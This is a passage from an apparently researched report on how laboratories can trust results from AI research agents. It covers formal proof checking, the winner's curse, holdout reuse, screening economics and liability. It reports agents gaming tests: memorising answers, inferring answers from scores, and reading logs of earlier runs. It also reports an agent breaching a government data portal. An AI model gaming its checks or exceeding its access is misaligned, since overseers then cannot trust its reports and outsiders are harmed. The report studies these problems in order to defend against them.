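Such a test proves more the more it differs from what the researcher optimised. Falck and colleagues tested Faraday on papers that apply AI to other sciences, a field it had not trained on, and it still beat both larger models on 60% of the figures. But the same kind of AI judge that scored this test had also supplied the rewards during training, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what such a judge scores highly.

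Human experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the researchers had picked cases where the judge already strongly favoured Faraday's work. Having people rank a random sample of figures would be a better test.

Even a convincing pass does not explain why the order of examples matters. The physics test will also become less useful once researchers start using it to choose between methods.

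### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has a stricter check than any of these. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly, a proof that passes is valid, regardless of why the author tried it or whether any reader can follow it.

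On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every zero has real part ½, apart from those at the negative even integers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. It had no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

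The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, matches its checks to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier:

- **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis.
- **Does the code compile?** Two researchers outside Anthropic compiled it.
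- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the one in Mathlib.
- **Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?** Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

The comparison with Mathlib's statement guards against proofs that rely on altered definitions. If someone redefined the zeta function as one with no zeros, the hypothesis would be trivially true and Lean would accept the proof. Users had worried about such cheating before. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, one recalled a proposed system for trading verified proofs, which others immediately found many ways to cheat.

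People therefore still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, but they can do so by reading only the statement and the definitions it uses, rather than 17 million lines. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* gives further reason to trust those definitions. The work it contributed to Mathlib includes proofs of familiar facts about its zeta function, such as ζ(2) = π²/6 and Euler's product formula, and a wrong definition would be unlikely to satisfy them all.

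On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been checking the draft by ordinary reading for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

The main work in formal checking is writing the proof in enough detail. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that this factor is probably very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why people have formalised few of the field's theorems. AI has made the work much cheaper. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI estimated the computing cost of ten new results at about $2,000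 in total and published a formal proof of each.

Some research claims have no usable check, and most can't be put in this form. For example, no set of axioms determines what a model trained on real text will score on a mathematics test.

Even in mathematics, a formal check covers only the formal proof. OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and released both a written proof and a formal one in Lean. In a paper that Torres describes, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs did not correspond. Lean's acceptance of the formal proof was therefore no evidence that the written proof was sound.

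## How can a test stay trustworthy when researchers optimise against it?

The proof checker Lean is as reliable after a million failed attempts at a proof as after one. Most research claims depend instead on a finite test, which becomes less reliable as people or agents use its scores to decide what to try next. A method may then score well by luck, which is likely when someone tries many methods and reports the best, or by exploiting flaws in the test, which is called reward hacking. A larger test makes lucky scores less likely but does little to prevent reward hacking.

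### The best of 150 equal methods

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods on a test with 2,000 questions, and each method would get 70% right on an endless supply of such questions. On this particular test, their scores will differ by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000) ≈ 0.010

or about one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the luckiest of the 150 methods will land about 2.65 standard errors above its true accuracy on average. It will appear to score 72.7%, or 2.7 points better than it is. Each score is an unbiased estimate when taken by itself, and the bias comes from picking the highest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

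The bias grows slowly as researchers try more methods. The best of 1,500 equally good methods would appear about 3.4 points better than it is. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the bias.

The laboratory's three-point gain from reordering training examples would therefore mean little if the agent had tried 150 orders and reported only one. An auditor needs to know how many methods the agent tried, and the agent's paper is a poor source for that number, given the post-hoc selection that Luo and colleagues found.

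*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck inflates the top scores on public leaderboards, an effect known as the winner's curse. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries were tied for first place at 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranked all the entries again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After rescaling for the sample size, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. Seven of the benchmark's 13 record increases in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping a benchmark private does not remove this bias, which comes from having a limited number of questions.

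### Methods that share questions

Competing methods usually face the same questions, so their errors are not independent. If a test happens to contain unusually easy questions, every method's score rises, and this shared luck does not help any of them to win. Only luck that differs between methods affects the ranking. If the errors of every pair of methods have correlation ρ, the winner's average excess in the example shrinks to

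√(1 − ρ) × 2.7 points

With ρ = 0.75, that is about 1.4 points. Variants of a single method tend to get the same questions right, so their correlation is likely to be high.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured the effect in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* by testing eight configurations of one small language model on questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was 3.1 points too high on average. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the winner's score was 18.9 points too high. Part of the difference arises because using eight questions instead of 64 nearly triples the standard error. But for a fixed total number of questions, sharing them was better in every comparison precise enough to judge.

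### When each attempt uses earlier scores

These calculations assume that the agent chose its methods before it saw any scores. But research agents usually work adaptively, with each score influencing the next attempt, so their methods can accumulate information about the particular test questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. A competition participant who knows nothing about the task submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions. The participant keeps the sets that score above 50%, which match the hidden answers slightly more often than chance would predict, and takes a majority vote among them on each question.

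On a 2,000-question test, the best of 150 random answer sets would score about 53%, and the majority vote about 56%. With 1,500 sets, the best would score about 54% and the majority vote about 69%. All of them would score 50% on new questions. For *k* answer sets and *n* questions, the error from picking the best set grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*), while the error from combining sets can grow as √(*k* / *n*).

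An ordinary analysis can have the same problem without intent to deceive. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier, and tested it on the held-out set. Its measured accuracy was over 63%, because the analyst had already used the held-out set to choose the attributes.

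### Limiting what a score reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout, which lets researchers consult held-out data many times while learning little about its peculiarities. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a method's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the difference is below a threshold, the algorithm returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that the two scores were close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added.

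The threshold is also noisy. Together, the two sources of noise limit any single held-out example's influence on the answers, so a researcher can't use the answers to tailor a method to individual examples. Each large difference uses up part of a budget, *B*, and the algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose a researcher submits *m* methods, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the method's true score, provided that fewer than *B* of the methods overfit the training data. The number of held-out examples this requires is of the order of

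(ln(*m*/β) / τ²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ))}

Because *m* appears only inside logarithms, the researcher can test a huge number of methods as long as few of them overfit. But the constants in the proof make the guarantee impractical for most tests. Keeping 150 answers within five points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, would require about 58 million examples. Dwork and colleagues ran a simulation with settings that the proof does not cover, and the algorithm still prevented overfitting with 10,000 held-out examples.

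Blum and Hardt designed their remedy, the Ladder, for competitions, where only the best score so far matters. The organiser sets a margin, η. If a submission beats the previous best by more than η, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it returns the previous best again, so the participant can't tell a slightly better submission from a much worse one. For a suitable η, the reported best score is, with high probability, within about

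(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

of the true best score so far, up to a constant factor. This holds however the participant chooses the *k* submissions. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k* / *n*). The Ladder's guarantee is loose for a test of ordinary size. With 2,000 questions and 150 submissions, the expression comes to 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

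A second version of the Ladder sets its margin automatically, reporting an improvement only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. This is a fairly lenient test of significance. Blum and Hardt attacked this version with random submissions on 4,000 labels, and its error stayed small while an ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's own, even though the Ladder hid small improvements.

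The Ladder has known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required number of test examples grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A laboratory would have the same problem if it gave every agent in a team a separate Ladder and let the agents share results. It could avoid this by using one Ladder for the whole team.

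### How much overfitting happens in practice

People have reused machine-learning benchmarks for years with less harm than the worst-case theory allows. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, which participants could see during the contest, with the final rankings on separate data. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But people's submissions did sometimes overfit the public rankings, so *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests agents on past Kaggle competitions, uses the final ones.

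Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Models were clearly less accurate on the new images, but their order barely changed. Each point of improvement on an old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old tests, the later models should have lost the most accuracy. The old scores overstated how well models would do on new images but were still a good guide to which model was better.

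One explanation is that the models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues showed that image classifiers make very similar predictions and that this lets researchers reuse a test more times before overfitting to it. The classifiers' errors are correlated, so chance produces smaller differences between their scores.

Research agents run far more experiments than people do, so this history may not apply to them. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied agents running on Claude Opus on eight machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. Each agent had up to several hundred attempts and saw only a score after each one. On all eight tasks, scores on the data that guided the search stayed close to scores on separate held-out data.

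The researchers then replaced the scores with a one-bit version of the Ladder, which revealed only whether a model had beaten the previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better on all eight tasks. The one-bit reply also puts a usable limit on the error in the best-so-far scores. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, only about 14 million sequences of replies are possible, so the agent can reach only that many different models for a given set of training data and random choices. On a test of 5,000 examples, the chance that any best-so-far score is off by more than 4.7 points is therefore at most 5%.

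Those tests were large, with at least 5,000 examples each. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found much more overfitting on small ones. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a test that was reused each round. The final test score was higher than accuracy on held-out data by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better final instructions, so a laboratory can't count on them to make up for a small test.

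Some of what looks like overfitting by agents may be caused by unreliable scoring. In earlier work on Kaggle tasks, picking agents' final submissions by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates what agents lost by relying on validation scores, because picking by test score also favours submissions that were lucky on that test. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a separate program to score every candidate on the same hidden data and a further hidden set to choose the final submission. Their agents beat an average of 81.5% of the human leaderboard after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, with no sign of the decline that earlier systems had shown in long runs. The researchers conclude that the earlier decline was caused by noise in the scoring, not memorisation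 of the data.

### How often agents game a test

Measured rates of gaming vary widely between studies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* (2026) reports 84% for Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that involve writing fast low-level code. The three models in that comparison averaged 78.5% on those tasks and 44.1% on algorithm design. The Anthropic monitor's 2.4%, from the August study, is near the bottom of this range. Because the studies set different tasks and define gaming differently, a laboratory cannot rely on any one of these figures and has to measure the rate on its own work.

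Gaming seems to get worse on harder problems and longer runs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to get hold of the answer instead of working it out, and that some do so after recognising that they are being tested. In *SpecBench*, the gap between the measured score and real performance widened as agents had more steps. A long unsupervised run therefore needs stronger safeguards than a short one.

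*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes gaming in a practical task. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts to write software that could identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited, using an imperfect speech transcript. The agents could see the examples that determined their score. Codex's error score was about ten times lower than Claude Code's, but each of its programs contained between 19 and 41 memorised verse numbers, while Claude Code's programs contained none.

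The researchers then added a held-out test, told the agents about it, withheld the expected answers from error reports, and separated the runs. The memorisation disappeared, but because they made these changes together, it's unclear which one mattered. Once the agents had stopped memorising, Codex's programs were better than Claude Code's at identifying and separating verses in the held-out recordings. An agent that games a test may still have found a good method, so a laboratory that discards all the agent's work could lose something useful.

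Agents can also get information from places that nobody thought of as part of the test. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built simulated worlds with invented scientific laws and asked agents to discover the laws by experiment. In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) concluded in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* that capable agents "will use any information channel the environment makes available". They don't consider this cheating in a moral sense, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant the runs were no longer independent. So they closed off the logs and restricted what agents could remember between runs. Askarbekuly and colleagues had similar trouble with agents that read the work of parallel runs and left notes for later ones.

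### What the defences miss

A laboratory can run the scorer on a separate system that holds the answers and returns only a score. This isolation stops an agent from reading the answers, editing the scoring program or inventing a result, but the agent can still work out answers from the scores, as Wen and colleagues' agents did by changing one prediction at a time. A Ladder with a one-point margin would hide such changes, because one answer in 2,000 moves the score by only 0.05 points. The version that sets the margin automatically gives less protection, because the margin shrinks when two submissions are nearly identical. Isolation also doesn't stop methods that exploit a pattern in the questions themselves.

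Using several dissimilar measures, as Anthropic's August study did, makes it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only one. But agents can learn to exploit a weakness that all the measures share, and they aren't rewarded for preserving qualities that no measure covers. For example, Rowstron and Chadha count the true laws an agent finds but don't subtract for false ones, so an agent that reports three true laws and two invented ones scores the same as an agent that reports only the three true ones.

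For a final test, the laboratory chooses one method and only then scores it on data not used in the search. The winner's curse does not affect this score, however long the search was, but the score can still be wrong by chance. When Hu and Tang measured improvement on 64 fresh questions, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. The final test therefore needs a large amount of fresh data.

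The laboratory also has to choose its finalist before running the final test. If it scored ten equally good finalists on a fresh 2,000-question test and reported the best, luck could again add about 1.6 points. If the final test has the same flaw as the search test, the same shortcut will raise scores on both, as some did in the April study. And if the underlying model's original training data included the test questions, limiting feedback won't help. Bertran and colleagues suggest using data collected after that training ended.

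Reviewing logs can show how an agent got its score. Askarbekuly and colleagues kept a record of every experiment, and a short program counted the memorised verse numbers in the final code. This kind of review requires a complete record that the agent can't alter and a reviewer who knows what gaming looks like. A lucky result leaves nothing suspicious in the log, so the reviewer should also count the attempts.

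Bertran and colleagues tested a further check, in which a fresh agent tries to reproduce a result from a very short description, without seeing the data that guided the search. Such a description can usually convey a good general method, but not hundreds of memorised answers. To create cases of overfitting, they gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Of the 102 models saved, 38 scored more than 10% better on that data than on held-out data. Given descriptions of at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), the fresh agent failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, but failed on only 6 of the other 64.

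The check would miss a shortcut that is easy to describe, such as choosing the most common answer, as one of Wen and colleagues' agents did on mathematics.

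## How much checking afterwards can replace screening beforehand?

A laboratory would not need merit review if it could run every idea and tell afterwards which ones had worked. Jan Leike of Anthropic, who worked on the April study with Wen and colleagues, proposed something close to this in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), in case AI models turn out to have poor research taste. Researchers could let the models try many things, including some that better taste would rule out, then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Whether volume can make up for poor taste in this way is partly a quantitative question.

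### How many successes are real

The base rate, *b*, is the share of attempted ideas that really work. A test's power, *P*, is the chance that a good idea passes it, and its false-positive rate, α, is the chance that a bad idea passes. The share of positive results that are true is then

*bP* / (*bP* + (1 − *b*)α)

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses an equivalent formula to support the claim in its title. When researchers test many unlikely hypotheses, false positives can easily outnumber true ones.

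Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 2% are good, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, 16 of the 20 good ideas and 49 of the 980 bad ones pass, so only about a quarter of the 65 that pass are good. An independent replication of those 65 with the same error rates then leaves about 12.8 good ideas and 2.5 bad ones, so about 84% of the remaining ideas are good.

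Replication helps much less when a test has low power. With 20% power, the first round would give 4 true successes and 49 false ones, and the replication would leave 0.8 true and 2.5 false. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated studies and gave the same warning. They cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

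Research agents can have low power simply because a good idea fails if the agent's code doesn't work. In *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), an automated system completed only 41% of its experiments. That system ran on a 2024 model, and newer agents probably lose fewer ideas this way.

### What a screen saves

At 10 GPU-hours a run, testing all 1,000 ideas and replicating the 65 successes takes 10,650 GPU-hours, or about 830 for each true finding that survives replication. Nearly all of that time goes to ideas that don't work. The table compares testing every idea with using one of two screens first: one that passes 75% of good ideas and 25% of bad ones, and one that passes half of each, which is no better than chance.

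| | No screen | Screen that predicts success | Screen unrelated to success |
|--|--|--|--|
| Good and bad ideas run | 20 and 980 | 15 and 245 | 10 and 490 |
| True and false successes, first run | 16 and 49 | 12 and 12.3 | 8 and 24.5 |
| True and false successes, after replication | 12.8 and 2.5 | 9.6 and 0.6 | 6.4 and 1.2 |
| Total GPU-hours | 10,650 | 2,843 | 5,325 |
| GPU-hours per true finding | about 830 | about 300 | about 830 |

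The first screen cuts the cost of a finding by almost two-thirds but loses a quarter of the findings. The second loses half the findings and leaves the cost of each unchanged, so it does no better than choosing half the proposals at random. Screening by the specialists who did about as well as chance at picking the better of two research ideas would have had a similar result.

When good ideas are rare, the compute needed per finding is roughly proportional to the share of bad ideas that a screen passes, divided by the share of good ideas it passes. Requiring reasons beforehand therefore saves compute only to the extent that the reasons predict success. It can even increase the compute needed if bad ideas tend to come with better arguments. A screen that passed 40% of good ideas and 60% of bad ones would raise the compute needed to about 1,230 GPU-hours per finding.

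If generating ideas takes almost no compute, the laboratory can make up the lost quarter by screening 1,333 ideas instead of 1,000, for a total of about 3,800 GPU-hours. It then gets the same number of findings, though not all of them are the ones it would have lost. A screen that is biased against one kind of idea, as NIH panels were against risky work, stays biased no matter how many proposals it reviews.

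Screening has helped real research agents, though the comparisons are rough. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generated about 5,000 ideas for improving the best existing methods on three machine-learning tasks. A language model scored each idea using a record of earlier results, and the system tested about 1,100 of them. Twenty-one succeeded, or about one for every 950 GPU-hours used.

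Of the screened ideas, 1–3% succeeded. When the researchers tested 300 ideas chosen at random, essentially none did. Even with no successes in 300 tests, the true rate could be up to about 1%, so screening may have only doubled the success rate or may have raised it far more. Nobody knows how many of the 3,900 ideas the system never tested were good. Weng and colleagues estimate that testing everything would have taken over 100,000 GPU-hours instead of about 20,000.

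In *CodeScientist*, a human expert did the screening, choosing 50 ideas from a pool of about 2,000 and adding brief comments to each. Six of the 50 led to findings that passed outside review, a code inspection and a replication with more data. In a pilot without human input, only two of 100 ideas passed an internal review. When Jansen and colleagues reran the 50 ideas without the comments, four of the six findings reappeared, so the choice of ideas probably mattered more than the comments, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

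Screening saves less when most proposals are already reasonable. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that analysed the limitations of a published method before proposing improvements, and needed about ten ideas for each success. At a base rate of 10%, each finding in the worked example takes about 180 GPU-hours without a screen and 80 with the better screen, so the saving per finding drops from over 500 GPU-hours to about 100.

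### When screening stops paying

The table leaves out the cost of screening. In the example with a 2% base rate, the better screen is worth using only if it costs less per idea than the price of about 5.1 GPU-hours, roughly half the cost of a run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $10, enough for a researcher whose time costs $100 an hour to spend six minutes on each proposal. For the 500 GPU-hour experiment on reordered training data, the researcher could spend about five hours. Human merit review is therefore hard to justify for small runs but easy to justify for large ones, provided the reviewer is as accurate as the screen in the table. A language model that reads proposals for a few cents could be worth using for either size of run.

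Screening is also more useful when checks take a lot of compute. Suppose the first run still takes 10 GPU-hours but a convincing replication takes 500, perhaps because it uses a much larger model. Each true finding then takes about 3,320 GPU-hours without a screen and about 1,530 with the better screen. But the laboratory could also skip screening, repeat each success with a low-compute run, and use the 500-hour check only on those that pass twice. That takes about 1,780 GPU-hours per true finding, nearly as few as with the better screen, and keeps slightly more of the good ideas (10.2, against 9.6).

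Leike suggested replicating only the most interesting findings. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, tested a similar policy in a model of a scientific community. They found that publishing single studies and then replicating those that attract interest was more efficient than replicating everything before publication. For a laboratory, the benefit depends on how much each replication costs. In the original example, replications make up only 6% of the total cost, so skipping some would save little. If each replication took 500 GPU-hours, replications would make up most of the total.

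People's time may be scarcer than computing time. Wen and colleagues call human researchers the bottleneck in alignment research and say the field has far too few people to pursue all its exciting directions. Reading 1,000 proposals for 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. Auditing all 65 first-round successes for four hours each would take about as long. If agents replicated the successes first, only about 15 would remain, and auditing them would take 61 hours. Under these assumptions, reading proposals would reduce the human time per true finding only if each audit took more than about 200 hours.

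This advantage disappears when no easy measurement separates successes from failures and a person has to judge every result. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let an automated system run for 417 hours. It produced 166 papers on AI research at about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers then spent about three weeks reviewing them and left 26 unread. Of the 140 papers they reviewed, 16 had an average score at the usual acceptance threshold for a leading conference, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, two reached the threshold.

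*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents an economic model of peer review in which making research easier to produce can reduce the amount of verified knowledge. A journal editor can't see the quality of a submission and relies partly on its scope, because weak researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate. As production gets easier, so does imitation. Past a certain point, the editor has to spend more reviewer time on weak work, and reviewers, who care about the value of what they review, offer less time. If the editor can see quality, easier production never lowers the amount of verified knowledge and can raise it. The model is theoretical, but a laboratory that chooses which results to audit by how impressive they look could have the same problem.

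### When replications share a flaw

The second round in the worked example works so well because a bad idea that passed once has only a 5% chance of passing again. Suppose a flaw in the shared training script leaks test questions into the training data for 1% of the bad ideas, or about ten of them, and makes each one succeed in every run. One replication then leaves 12.8 true findings and 12.2 false ones. A second replication with the same script leaves 10.2 true and 9.9 false. It removes none of the false findings caused by the leak, while a fifth of the true findings fail by chance. Further replications would lower the share of remaining findings that are true.

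Ioannidis's formula includes a separate term for bias, meaning anything other than chance that produces a finding where there should be none. Moonesinghe and colleagues leave this term out, and warn that replication works only with full and unselective reporting.

A reader of *Alignment is not solved* objected to Leike's proposal, arguing that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model may all make the same ones. The reader added that research involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot and which patterns deserve attention, so nobody can isolate the doubtful ones and check only those.

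There is evidence that models' mistakes do overlap. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined mistakes in the automatic marking of a small model's mathematics answers. When the model answered the same question eight times, the marking errors had a correlation, ρ, of 0.53. The number of independent answers that *k* correlated ones are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For eight answers this gives 1.7. The total could never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.9, however many times the model answered. Research replications may be less strongly correlated than these answers, but the 1/ρ limit applies to any group of checks with a common source of error.

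Using a different model for the check helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of the errors they reported, while two different models shared 37–46%. Some of that difference could arise because the models report different numbers of errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that mistakes overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the two best models available may be less independent than a laboratory hopes.

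Changing how results are checked can catch more errors than changing who checks them. *CodeScientist* flagged 19 discoveries, and outside reviewers who read only the papers approved 13. An expert then rejected seven of those, including three effects that vanished with a larger sample. In another rejected discovery, an agent supposedly did better because it built and verified a graph of its surroundings, but the code showed that it never used the graph and picked its actions at random. Jansen and colleagues describe finding such errors as laborious.

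It also matters whether a replication repeats the program or the idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) took a set of ideas for improving a classifier and had agents write several programs for each. They picked the idea whose programs did best on average, kept its best program, and tested it on separate data. The chosen programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points under two ways of running the agents. New programs for the same ideas gained only 0.10 and 0.35, counting failed programs as losses. A few tasks produced most of the difference, and on the typical task it was close to zero. Still, a laboratory needs a fresh implementation if it wants to publish the idea or use it elsewhere, but not if it only wants the winning program.

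Drug companies automated their laboratories to test far more molecules, but according to *Badapple*, a paper on misleading compounds, throughput alone did not improve productivity. Some molecules react with the test itself or bind to many targets, so they repeatedly look promising, and running the same test again would not expose them. The field concluded that choosing molecules also required expert attention. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge technical gains. This shows that cheaper early tests need not make the final product cheaper, because a molecule that passes them can still fail in patients. The rise had many causes, though, so it doesn't measure the effect of screening by volume.

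*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that much of empirical science lacks the strong automatic tests that software has, so agents that only speed up analysis could produce many plausible positive results. In such fields, filtering these results requires controls and new experiments, which usually take far more resources than 10 GPU-hours of compute.

### What the calculation leaves out

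The arithmetic counts only the resources that experiments use, not the harm they might do, which is a matter for hazard review.

It also treats every idea as either good or bad. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this assumption in Ioannidis's model. Real effects vary in size and in their value to a laboratory. If one of the 12.8 findings is worth more than all the others together, a screen that loses a quarter of the findings may lose almost none of their total value or most of it, depending on whether it loses that one. The average cost per finding would be the same in both cases.

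Finally, the calculation treats the 935 ideas that fail in the first round as pure waste, although their results can improve the next proposals. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turned ideas into code and ran them in bulk. On a task that involved training a small language model quickly, GPT-5 did significantly better when it proposed 240 ideas in three rounds, with results from earlier rounds in view, than when it proposed 240 without seeing any results. Screening out an idea, even a bad one, means losing this information.

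Learning from results had limits too. When the researchers used the scores to train a model that proposed ideas, the average idea improved but the best one did not, because the model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. The search over successive rounds, run with Claude Opus 4.5 and 800 ideas, cut the small model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human experts on a public leaderboard had already reached 2.1 minutes.

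## Which experiments must be approved before they are run?

Some experiments need approval in advance, however well the laboratory can check their results. An audit can reject a false result, but it can't undo harm that the experiment has already done. A run that fails to improve a model wastes some of the laboratory's computing time, but one that breaks into another company's computers or releases a pathogen harms other people, and replicating the result doesn't help them.

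### Paying for harm or preventing it

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling the risk of accidents. Liability makes people who cause harm pay for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to take care. Regulation imposes precautions beforehand. Shavell identified four factors that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

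Liability leaves the choice of precautions to whoever runs the activity, so it works well when they understand the risk better than an authority would. The operator of a research agent usually knows more than a government about the agent's tools and network access. But an agent that designs its own experiments may try something its operator never considered, so the operator knows less about the risks than a factory owner who planned the production line. An outside authority would know even less unless it could read a description of the run.

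The ability to pay matters because nobody can lose more than they own. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $10 million, so the precaution is worth its price. But a laboratory with $100 million in assets would expect to pay only $1 million, so it would save money by skipping the precaution. Large AI companies could pay more, but not enough to cover a pandemic. The agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so liability affects it only through its operator.

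The incentive shrinks further if whoever causes the harm might escape responsibility. If there is an even chance that nobody traces the harm to the same laboratory, its expected payment falls to $500,000. Pathogens are hard to trace, and people still dispute whether the virus that causes Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals. Software agents leave logs, which should make tracing easier, but the operator usually holds them. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

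Liability has the advantage of requiring less administrative work than prior review. Courts deal only with cases in which someone alleges harm, while reviewers must look at every experiment, including the great majority that are harmless. The agents in Anthropic's August study proposed 1,601 methods. A 15-minute hazard review of each would have taken about 400 hours, even though the experiments only trained small models on a single GPU.

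Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither system is always better and that using both is generally an advantage. For research agents, whether a run needs approval depends mostly on how much it could harm outsiders. If the 500 GPU-hour experiment on reordered training data runs on a sealed machine, it mainly risks the laboratory's own computing time, which the laboratory already has good reason to protect. An agent that can reach the internet or order DNA could cause harm that its operator can't pay for or that nobody traces. Liability works worst in those conditions, so approval in advance is worth requiring.

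### When a backer shares only the gains

Judging research by its results can also encourage dangerous experiments, if good results earn a reward and bad ones cost nothing. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−50) = −35

A backer who collects 100 on success and pays nothing on failure expects to receive 10. The backer therefore expects to profit if backing the project costs less than 10, even though the world would be better off without the project.

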